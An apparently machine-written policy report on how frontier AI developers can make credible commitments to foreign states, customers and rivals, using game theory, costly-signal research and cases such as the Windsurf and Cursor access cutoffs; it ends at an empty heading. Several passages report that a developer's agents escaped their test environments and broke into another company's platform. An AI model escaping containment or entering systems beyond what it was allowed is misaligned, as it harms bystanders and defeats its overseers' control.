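# How frontier AI developers can credibly constrain themselves toward outside states and firms

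## What outside states and firms fear from a frontier AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds AI systems at or near the limit of what such systems can do. American examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They sell access to their models to businesses, public bodies and individuals in many countries. Most of these customers have no vote or board seat at the developer, and neither do the governments and companies that buy nothing from it. In this report, outsiders are the foreign states and other firms that a developer's power affects but that do not control the developer.

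Three events at OpenAI in 2026 show why outsiders might worry. On 1 September the company named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level above High in its own scheme for rating dangerous capabilities. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that the company had already slowed work on Astra after its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step direction) escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, another company's AI platform. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had just bought. A foreign ministry or a software firm could want some assurance after these events even if it didn't suspect OpenAI of malice.

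### Why a promise is hard to believe

The obvious way to reassure outside states and firms is to make a promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a commitment as a promise to do or not do something in the future, and calls it credible if adversaries believe that the promiser will keep it. The paper is about how the United States could reassure other states about AI, but the definition also fits a company. Game theory adds the condition that others must believe the promise because keeping it will still be the promiser's best or only option when the time comes. Patell and Guest acknowledge that people sometimes believe promises that fail this test, but someone designing a promise should not count on that.

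The problem is that a developer makes a promise now but must keep it later, when breaking it may be more profitable. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to build its product on a developer's model, and the developer promises never to cut it off. If the firm doesn't build, both get 0. If it builds and the developer keeps its promise, each gains 2. But once the firm has built, the developer could gain 3 by cutting it off and taking over its customers, leaving the firm with a loss of 1. The firm expects the developer to prefer 3 to 2, so it doesn't build, and both get 0 instead of 2. If the developer accepts beforehand a penalty of more than 1 for breaking its promise, cutting the firm off would bring it less than 2. The firm can then safely build, and the developer gains 2 without incurring the penalty.

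The numbers are invented, but they show why a company might want to bind itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists the difficulty of making credible commitments among the things that can prevent mutual gains. That discussion concerns dealings between AI agents, and between agents and people, but the same arithmetic applies to companies. Patell and Guest similarly argue that reassuring an adversary need not be a concession, because the United States would do it for its own benefit, to make war less likely, much as it sometimes shaped its nuclear forces in the Cold War for stability rather than for winning.

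Advanced AI may change these numbers. If the gain from breaking the promise grows from 3 to 30, the penalty has to exceed 28, and the agreed penalty of 2 no longer deters the developer. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Penalties that look heavy today may be trivial to a party that AI has since made far richer and stronger. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the people in charge may leave, or may come to want other things once great power is within reach. Patell and Guest are writing about governments, but the type shift problem is if anything worse for a developer, because a company can change hands faster than most states change rulers.

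### Five audiences

Rival states fear that the developer's systems will be used against them. Patell and Guest describe the most extreme version of this fear, in which one country alone has AI that is better than humans at most or all cognitive tasks. That country might use it to design new weapons, mount devastating cyberattacks or run influence operations abroad. It might even gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that it could dominate other states in every form of power indefinitely, and could then threaten its rivals' survival. Nobody knows whether such an advantage is possible. Among other things, the leading country would have to limit the harm from a retaliatory attack to a bearable level. But a government that believes in the danger may strike first or rush its own AI development with less care. The scholars Patell and Guest cite disagree widely about how likely a first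 strike is.

Patell and Guest give several reasons why a state might fear a company that has no army. The company's home government may buy its systems, as in 2025, when the US military made awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The company and its government may also grow closer. And a rival state may believe they have close links when they have few. After AlphaGo, a DeepMind system, beat human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the firm's capabilities as an extension of American state power. A rival state would therefore need promises that the developer will not build or sell the means of attacking it, and that the developer's home government will not get hold of them anyway. The developer has the authority to make only the first promise.

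Reassuring a rival may still take less than this suggests. A real government is unlikely to be certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would abuse it. Patell and Guest argue that, given this much doubt, reassurance only has to keep the rival's fear below the point at which an attack looks worthwhile, and only until the balance changes again. The argument applies reasonably well to a developer, so a partial or time-limited promise can be worth making.

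A dependent state, whose tax office or hospitals run on a foreign model, has nearly the opposite fear, that the developer will withdraw the model or raise the price once switching has become too expensive. It needs a promise of supply for a fixed term at a predictable price, with enough notice to move a ministry's work elsewhere. Here too, the developer may not have the final say, because its home government can order a shutoff, as the US government did in June 2026.

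Customer firms also fear losing access, and they fear that their supplier will copy their product. TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025) notes that for many start-ups, the companies that provide the underlying models are also the biggest competitors. Such a firm would want access to the models on the same terms as the developer's own products, and a promise that the developer will not use what it learns from serving the firm to build a substitute.

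Competitors are harder to satisfy. A rival laboratory may think that everyone should slow down and still refuse to do so, because it expects to lose its place if the others don't. A unilateral pledge by one developer to slow down does not remove this problem and may make it worse, since a rival gains most from racing when the other side has stopped. The competitor needs a conditional promise that the developer will hold back for as long as the competitor does, and some way to check whether the developer is holding back.

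A bystander has no contract with the developer and may have no dealings with it at all. It fears that the developer's agents will enter its systems, as happened to Hugging Face. It needs the developer to promise to contain its agents, give prompt warning if they get in, and repair any damage. Even a sincere developer may lack the skill to keep that promise, so penalties for bad faith address only part of the risk.

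These promises can also conflict. A developer that promises never to withdraw a model from a dependent state gives up the option of cutting off access to protect bystanders if the model turns out to be dangerous or the state misuses it. Some right to cut off access is therefore legitimate, but customers have difficulty telling its legitimate use from a commercial one. Both of the following cases depend on that distinction.

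### Windsurf in 2025 and Cursor in 2026

Windsurf made a coding tool that ran on models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude, and competed with Anthropic's Claude Code. In early June 2025, after press reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for about $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of the Claude 3.x capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, with less than a week's notice. Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now published by Cognition, the AI company that later bought Windsurf, says that Windsurf had always been willing to pay. Other suppliers had some capacity but not enough, so Windsurf removed the models for free and trial users, unless they brought their own access keys, and offered everyone Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount.

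In 2025, Windsurf lost most of its direct supply of Claude models for about six weeks because of a planned sale to OpenAI that later fell through. *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan thought selling Claude to OpenAI would be "odd". Kaplan gave a shortage of computing capacity as another reason. *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (Van Klinken, 2025) pointed out at the time that, as far as the public knew, Windsurf was still independent. On 11 July, *OpenAI's $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses* (Garfinkle, 2025) reported the end of the purchase. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and Cognition bought what remained. By 16 July, paying users again had direct access to a Claude model, this time the newer Claude Sonnet 4.

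SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it proposed to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would give it no future models in the meantime. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It wrote that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The violation was distillation, which means training one's own model on the output of someone else's. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change of control at Cursor. OpenAI used that right and gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided.

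Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, answered that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure" (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*, 2026). He said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On 12 November it extended access without naming a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, under which the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, keeps OpenAI's models and gains the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that OpenAI credited technical progress by the two teams and spoke of stronger protections around the use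 of its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI has not explained why it relented. Clubic repeats some guesses from the news site TechCrunch, such as that OpenAI wanted revenue before its stock market listing, but notes that they are unconfirmed.

Grok Build regained access to its models because two large companies struck a bargain. The protections OpenAI announced limit how the customer may use the models, and neither company has announced any new limit on OpenAI's freedom to stop supplying them. A dependent state with less to offer than SpaceX could not expect the same result. If it ran half its services on one developer's models, it would also suffer far more while it waited than a customer that used them for 5% of its traffic.

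OpenAI's complaint also deserves weight. If its account is right, OpenAI relied on promises from Twitter and xAI that proved worthless. A developer that commits to supplying a customer will want commitments in return, above all that the customer will not copy its models, and those commitments must be equally credible.

### Disclosure and restraint

Patell and Guest distinguish two ways to make a commitment credible, either of which OpenAI might have used in advance to make Cursor's trust reasonable. The promiser can inform others about its intentions, or it can change its own choices so that breaking the promise is no longer in its interest or no longer possible. For a developer, the first is disclosure, which gives outsiders information about models, plans or conduct but no power over decisions. The second is restraint, which takes options away from the developer.

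The right remedy for an outsider's fear depends on the source of that fear. If a developer means well and would gain nothing by breaking its word, but cannot prove this, disclosure may solve the problem. If the developer would gain by breaking its word, disclosure would only confirm the fear, and the developer's options or incentives have to change. A single step can do some of both. A public pledge informs outsiders and also puts the developer's reputation at stake, which gives it somewhat more reason to keep its word.

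The Cursor contract is an example of information without restraint. Cursor could read in it that OpenAI might cancel after a change of control, but knowing this did not reduce OpenAI's power to cancel. A contract that restrained OpenAI would have left out that right or set a heavy penalty for using it. OpenAI would then have had to keep supplying a group of companies that, by its own account, had broken its terms before.

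## How to test whether a promise would be kept

A penalty deters a developer only if someone discovers that the developer broke its promise. A customer notices immediately when its supplier cuts off a model. But it may never find out that the supplier studied its usage to build a competing product, and a rival state may never find out that a developer sold a hacking tool to its home government. An outsider judging a promise therefore has to ask how likely detection is as well as how large the penalty is. The test has five steps:

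1. Name the forbidden action and estimate what it would be worth to the developer when the temptation is greatest.
2. Estimate the chance that someone the developer doesn't control would detect the action and could prove it.
3. Estimate the penalty that the developer would actually suffer, including lost business.
4. Multiply the chance of detection by the penalty. The promise holds if the result is larger than the gain.
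5. Repeat the calculation for a much more powerful developer, and for one with different people in charge.

Suppose, as an illustration, that breaking a promise would bring a developer 100.

| Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected loss | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 | No |
| 0.9 | 60 | 54 | No |
| 0.5 | 150 | 75 | No |
| 0.9 | 150 | 135 | Yes |

Better detection alone raises the expected loss from 30 to 54, and a heavier penalty alone raises it to 75. Only the two together bring it above 100. With a penalty of 60, even certain detection would raise the expected loss only to 60, so a customer that negotiates hard for inspection rights but accepts a token penalty gains little.

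In the table, the developer keeps the gain of 100 even if it is caught. If outsiders can detect the breach early enough to cancel the gain, the developer profits only from an undetected breach. At a detection probability of 0.9, its expected gain drops to 10, and a penalty of 60 is more than enough to deter a breach.

### When the gain grows

Now suppose that the developer's systems become much more capable and the gain rises to 1,000. The strongest arrangement in the table still imposes an expected loss of only 135, so the power shift problem returns. The penalty would have to exceed 1,111 at a detection rate of 0.9, and 1,000 even with perfect detection. Early detection still helps. If the developer loses the gain whenever it is caught, it would expect to keep only 100 of the 1,000, which is less than its expected loss of 135. But a more powerful developer may also be harder to catch.

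Political scientists study this problem in preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival before the rival becomes too strong. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) considers a party that is weak now but will be strong later. To avoid a fight, it must promise its stronger adversary at least as much as the adversary could secure by using its power today. Once the weak party has grown strong, it may want to break that promise, and if the shift in power is large and fast enough, it certainly will. The adversary foresees this and attacks while it still can. This can happen even when neither side misunderstands the other. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (Political Violence at a Glance) explains that both would prefer a guarantee to a costly war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

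Outsiders facing a developer usually have milder options than war. A ministry might turn down a good model because it expects to be at the supplier's mercy in three years, and a customer might pay more to buy from a weaker supplier. A rival state might go further and sabotage a data centre.

Detection can sometimes prevent a power shift. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* describes work with Alexandre Debs on shifts that come from a state's own military investment. If adversaries can see the investment perfectly, the state knows that investing would provoke an attack, so it doesn't invest and peace holds. War requires some uncertainty about whether the state is investing. A developer's growth also depends on decisions that outsiders might observe, such as building a data centre or training a larger model. The comparison is limited, however, because the state holds back for fear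 of attack, and most of a developer's customers can't make a comparable threat.

### Four costly signals

A developer that wants outsiders to believe its promise can send a costly signal, an action that is convincing because it is costly to take or would make breaking the promise costly. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands by creating a cost they bear only if they don't follow through, or sink costs by spending money at the outset. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

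Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two kinds of costly signal differ both in when the cost is incurred and in whether it depends on later conduct. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds.

| | Same cost whatever the sender does later | Cost depends on whether the sender keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| Paid later | Installment cost | Tying hands |

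CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It counts public commitments to test models as tying hands, because a company that backs out damages its reputation. Anthropic's safety policy shows that this risk may be a weak constraint. The company had promised to delay developing or releasing dangerous models. In early 2026, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* (2026), it revised the policy so that it would no longer delay if it believed it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Critics objected, but the prospect of criticism had not prevented the change.

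Anthropic incurred something like a sunk cost in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model could carry out cyberattacks. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that the company published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, even though it did not intend to release the model to the public. Anthropic can't recover any sales it lost by waiting. Outsiders can't easily tell how large that loss was, since selected technology partners did get access through Project Glasswing.

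*The Mythos Deferral*, by Karpf, reports that Anthropic also committed $100 million in credits to that programme. This resembles an installment cost if Anthropic pays as the partners use the credits. Quek distinguishes installments that the sender cannot avoid paying from those it might stop paying. An installment that the sender might stop paying is itself a promise, and it may need to carry a penalty for non-payment before anyone should rely on it. Credits for a company's own product may also cost the company much less than their face value.

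A reducible cost is one that the sender pays now and can recover later by doing what it said it would do. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters. The shelters would reduce its losses in a later war, so its threat to fight becomes more believable. For promises by AI developers, CSET suggests investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can examine. This fits the definition only loosely, because a developer could profit from such models even while breaking other promises. A hypothetical data centre would fit better if an AI company built it to run its models for one country's hospitals and could earn back the cost only by continuing to serve them. A deposit that a third party returns only if the developer keeps its promise would work the same way.

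Quek also tested how people respond to the four kinds of signal. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war unless another country withdrew from disputed territory. Each participant saw one kind of signal, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out its threat.

| Signal | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
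| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

At the low cost level, only reducible costs made the threat more believable. High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs also helped, but the difference between no installment cost and a high one could easily be chance. The study has clear limits as a guide to AI promises because the participants were members of the public judging an imaginary threat. The wording also evidently affected the answers, since scores in the no-cost column range from 3.11 to 4.45, so comparisons along a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

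Real audiences also have their own suspicions. In a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the author interprets Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's account of the company's support for transparency laws as a way of telling investors that it has a head start in complying with them. A reader who thinks the laws give Anthropic a commercial advantage has little reason to see its support for them as a sacrifice.

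### Why an aggressive actor would copy the signal

Participants in Quek's experiment found high sunk costs persuasive, but Patell and Guest argue that a state facing a rival with overwhelming AI should not be persuaded by them. In their adaptation of Fearon's model, State A is either restrained or aggressive, and State B can't tell which. A sends a signal, and B decides whether to attack. If B holds back, A acquires a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

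Suppose that a war would cost each side 40, and that exploiting the advantage would be worth 100 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained A would accept up to 40 in sunk costs to avoid the war. An aggressive A would accept up to 140, because it would also gain the 100. An aggressive A would therefore send any sunk-cost signal that a restrained A would send, and exploit its advantage later. The same is true of installment costs, because A has to bear them whether or not it exploits its advantage.

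Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much B can learn from the signal. If B believes that 300 of 1,000 possible developers are aggressive, and all 1,000 would send the signal, B's estimate of the chance that a sender is aggressive stays at 30%. If all 700 restrained developers would send it but only a quarter of the aggressive ones would, 75 of the 775 senders are aggressive, and B's estimate falls to about 10%. The estimate falls further the less willing aggressive developers are to send the signal compared with restrained ones, so B learns nothing from even a very burdensome signal if both types would send it.

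Tying hands can work even when B's belief about A doesn't change. In Patell and Guest's model, both types accept the penalty, so B still sees a 30% chance that A is aggressive. But if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from exploiting its advantage, neither type will do so, and B is safe. Reducible costs can work in the same way, and they don't depend on anyone being willing to punish A afterwards, because A has already paid.

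A penalty does reveal intentions in one special case, when an aggressive state would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused and risk its rivals catching up. A large enough penalty can then make that state refuse the commitment, while a restrained state accepts. Even in this case, Patell and Guest find that sunk and installment costs do not separate aggressive states from restrained ones.

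### Foreclosure guarantees

The power shift problem arises because a penalty has to grow with the temptation to break the promise. A foreclosure guarantee avoids this by making the forbidden action impossible or extremely difficult. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. Reiter recounts his argument that states can make commitments credible by ensuring that going back on them would be impossible or excessively damaging to themselves. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the standard example of a driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws out the steering wheel. That driver is making a threat, and Leskelä warns that better ways of committing make threats more effective too.

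AI companies can already give up the ability to take some actions. When Meta published the weights (the learned numbers that make a model run) of its Llama models, it could no longer in practice take those models back from anyone who had downloaded them. A state that depends on Llama and has its own computers could keep using its copy even if Meta turned hostile. But this doesn't guarantee access to later models, and it leaves Meta unable to cut off someone who misuses the weights.

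Reassuring a rival state is much harder. Patell and Guest consider guaranteeing that AI systems either lack dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design new weapons, or would refuse to use them, even if the operator ordered it. Developers don't yet know how to make refusals reliable. Removing dangerous capabilities is also hard, because they may appear as a by-product of general progress. And a model that refuses to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that lead to them.

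The rival would also have to believe that the models it knows about are safe and that no secret models exist. Ruling out secret models might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. Even a perfect guarantee could lapse with the next generation of systems. Patell and Guest suggest that each system might refuse to help build a successor that lacks the same guarantee, but this would be very hard to achieve. It could also be dangerous, because people may need to change an AI system's goals to correct a mistake, and the same technique could lock in bad or malicious principles.

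### How much reassurance is enough

Suppose the outsider would lose 40 by taking preventive action and 200 if the developer exploited it. If it waits, its expected loss is 200 times the chance of exploitation, which exceeds 40 when that chance is above 20%. The outsider therefore acts if it puts the chance at 30%, where the expected loss is 60, but waits if it puts the chance at 10%, where the expected loss is 20. This means that a signal some aggressive developers would still send can prevent a conflict, even though it leaves real doubt about the developer's intentions.

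Doubts about the technology lower the figure further. An outsider might see a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that this developer would get one if it is, and a 60% chance that the developer would then abuse it. The product is 15%, which is below the threshold even though the outsider thinks the developer probably has bad intentions.

Type shift, in which a restrained developer later turns aggressive, raises the chance of exploitation again. Suppose the outsider whose belief in bad intent has fallen to about 10% also sees a 15% chance that a restrained developer will turn aggressive before it gains great power. The total chance of exploitation is then about 23%, and preventive action looks worthwhile again. Patell and Guest's model of type shift has the same threshold, the cost of preventive action divided by the loss from exploitation. A binding penalty is less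 vulnerable to type shift than a good reputation because it also deters new leaders, unless they value the forbidden action more than the penalty's designers expected.

If adversaries are very confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it against them, Patell and Guest think a credible commitment would be difficult but might be possible with both considerable policy effort and technical breakthroughs. They think it more realistic that adversaries will remain uncertain, in which case restraint could be particularly effective. They expect that any single measure would probably be inadequate and recommend combining several.

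The 20% threshold also depends on what preventive action costs. If leaving its supplier would cost a state 150, the state would stay until its belief passed 75%. A developer should not take such a customer's decision to stay as evidence of trust.

### What changes for a company

Some of Patell and Guest's pessimism comes from features of governments that companies don't share. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and point out that a state with a decisive advantage might no longer care what other states think. A company must answer to courts and depends on customers and investors who can take their money elsewhere.

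Courts help with the power shift problem because they can still enforce a judgment against a developer that has outgrown its customers. But they can enforce only what the developer agreed to. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel after the takeover, so cancelling was not a breach. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so damages only weakly deter an action that would harm a whole country. And a rival state may not expect a fair hearing in an American court.

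Sunk costs can be more informative between a developer and its customers than between states. In the earlier example of a firm that builds on a developer's model, the developer gains 2 by keeping its promise and 3 by cutting the firm off. If the 2 is a yearly profit, an honest developer that keeps the customer for ten years earns 20, while a dishonest one that serves it for a year and cuts it off in the second earns 5. If winning the customer requires an outlay of 10, only the honest developer will pay it. Here the honest side has more to gain from being trusted, whereas in Patell and Guest's model the aggressive side does. But if AI raises the gain from a cutoff to 30, the dishonest developer earns 32 and will pay the 10 too.

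Investors are a less certain check. They may punish a breach that drives customers away but welcome one that destroys a competitor. They can also sell the company to an owner who never made the promise. CSET cautions more generally that companies may think about the costs of signals differently from governments, and that their interests may differ from their home country's.

A company also lacks sovereignty, so its government can prevent it from keeping a promise. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred non-US nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic suspended both models for all users a day later, and the department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes the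 directive as the administration's first order that an AI company restrict access to a model. A foreign customer therefore has to estimate the risk of a government order separately from the risk that the developer breaks its word. If the customer estimates a 25% chance of such an order during its contract, no penalty on the developer can bring the risk of losing the model below 25%.

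## How to write a promise that can be held against the developer

The wording of a promise limits what a court can enforce. Customers and foreign governments are also unlikely to punish a broken promise unless they can agree that the developer broke it, and vague wording makes it easier for the developer to argue that it didn't.

Suppose a developer announces that it is "committed to providing reliable access for our international partners". A health ministry that runs its hospital records on the developer's model can't tell from this whether it is a partner, what counts as reliable, or what it would receive if access ended. A usable promise needs seven parts, and the table shows how the developer could supply them.

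| Part | Question it answers | Term in the rewritten promise |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | Who may rely on the promise? | The health ministry and the 40 hospitals on its list |
| Act | What must the developer do or not do? | Keep the current model running, or supply one that does at least as well on the ministry's tests, at a price that rises no faster than inflation |
| Trigger | What starts or suspends the duty? | The duty starts on signing. The developer may suspend an account if someone uses it for a cyberattack, or the model if a fault endangers patients |
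| Decider | Who judges whether the trigger has occurred? | The developer may act alone for 72 hours. After that a panel decides, with one member from each side and a third whom those two choose |
| Duration | How long does the promise last? | Five years, including under any new owner of the developer |
| Amendment | How can the terms change? | Both sides must agree in writing |
| Remedy | What follows a breach? | Twelve more months of supply, and the cost of moving to another supplier, paid from a deposit that a bank holds |

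The panel is needed because the developer, if it decided alone, could present a commercial cutoff as a safety measure, and the ministry, if it decided alone, could make the developer keep serving an attacker. The remedy includes a year of continued supply because a hospital that loses its records system needs the system more than it needs damages.

These terms would burden the developer, so it would probably charge for them. They also wouldn't cover orders from its home government, which it can't promise to disobey. It could promise to warn the customer and give a refund if such an order required it to break the terms.

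Bystanders can't negotiate with a developer as a ministry can, because nobody knows in advance whose systems the developer's agents will enter. The developer can instead name a class of beneficiaries in its promise, such as any organisation whose systems its agents enter without permission. If the beneficiary is a rival state, the panel that hears its claims would probably have to sit outside the developer's home country.

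### Six published promises

Most public promises by AI companies, and most proposals for such promises, lack several of the seven parts. In the table, "Open" marks a term that a proposal leaves for the adopter to decide.

| Text | Beneficiary | Act | Trigger | Decider | Duration | Amendment | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter clause, 2018 | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
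| Windfall Clause, 2020 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Open | Open | Open | Partly |
| White House commitments, 2023 | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| If-then commitment, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No | Partly | Partly | The developer | No | No | No |
| White House Accord, 2026 | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |

The clause in OpenAI's 2018 Charter is the most dramatic of the six. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. It said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". That is more precise than most pledges, but OpenAI named nobody to estimate the chance or to judge whether the other project shared its values. A competitor that put its own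 chance at 60% could do nothing if OpenAI put it at 40%. OpenAI also left the form of the assistance to case-by-case agreements. The Charter contains no procedure for changing it, so a competitor that wants to rely on the clause has to check whether it still stands.

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. A firm that signs it agrees to give away a share of its profits if they ever become extremely large, for example above 1% of gross world product, which would now be more than $1 trillion a year. The trigger is a good one because accountants already measure profit, although a firm might try to shift profits to affiliates that never signed. The clause is meant to be a binding contract, so a court could order payment. Each firm's contract would determine who could go to court and how the parties could change the terms. The clause addresses the fear that one company will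 keep the gains from AI, but it would not protect a state from attack or a customer from losing service.

### If-then commitments

A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. In the primer's example, a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may release such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice from it. It must also store the weights so that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If it can't do both, it should not even keep the model.

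People who disagree about the risk can still support this form of promise. Someone who expects the capability soon can expect safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive is agreeing to little more than testing.

It is hard to find out whether a model has the capability. The ideal experiment would give one group of novices the model and another only ordinary resources, then compare their ability to build the weapon, but nobody could run it responsibly. Researchers can have volunteers do similar laboratory work on a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. The primer therefore suggests a buffer, requiring the safeguards once tests show the capability is near. This reduces the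 danger of acting too late, but someone still has to judge what counts as near.

The policies of that time left this judgement to the developers. OpenAI's policy allowed it to continue developing only models that scored "high" or lower after safeguards, so it could keep developing a model that started at "critical" if it judged that its own safeguards had lowered the score enough. Google DeepMind's policy set capability thresholds but let the company choose the matching safeguards case by case. An outsider could learn from either policy roughly what the company feared, but could not predict what it would have to do.

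### Government-brokered pledges

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found the wording often too vague to apply. For example, the companies promised to protect children and to empower their trust and safety teams, without defining how much was enough. The scope also changed between signings. The July 2023 commitments covered models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier, while the September 2023 version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Under the July wording, a smaller company could release its strongest model yet without being covered, because a competitor's model was still better.

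The commitments had a rough end date, since the companies said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. But the White House created no way to monitor compliance, and voluntary measures carry no penalty for breaking them.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including China's Zhipu AI and France's Mistral AI, agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. This resembles an if-then commitment, except that each company sets its own threshold. The text encourages companies to consult their home governments about the thresholds where appropriate, but a limit agreed with a developer's home government would do little to reassure a rival state that fears that government.

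Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. President Trump called the one-page text "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Each signatory agreed to four things:

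- controls that monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and prevent them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

The Accord is stronger than the 2023 commitments in one respect: it requires someone other than management to judge whether the controls work. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The auditor reports to the company's own board. The value of these reports depends on the auditor's access, which is far greater for an evaluator embedded in the company than for one who reads what the company sends.

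The accord's signatories also write that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves, but they set no date for doing so (text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Their promise to meet regularly to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

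Some deadlines came later, when the White House announced after a meeting on 3 December that the companies would form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes more cautious wording for the board committees, which the companies "will aim to" convene by the January date. The deadlines are an improvement because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. They don't help anyone judge whether the auditor is any good, which is much harder.

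A company like Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into, would still have no claim under the Accord. Adding one sentence would give it a claim: "If a signatory's agents enter another organisation's systems without permission, the signatory will notify that organisation within 24 hours of finding out and pay for the damage." This sentence specifies a beneficiary, an act, a trigger and a remedy. A signatory might object that its liability would be unlimited, but a cap on damages could fix that.

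Outsiders can at least read the Accord. In June 2026 Trump ordered a separate voluntary scheme under which the government reviews frontier models before release. In August, Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the administration was keeping the scheme's rules private. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, urged Trump to publish them. A foreign government can't rely on terms it hasn't seen, and may reasonably suspect that they give the US government advantages it would object to.

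### How far companies documented compliance

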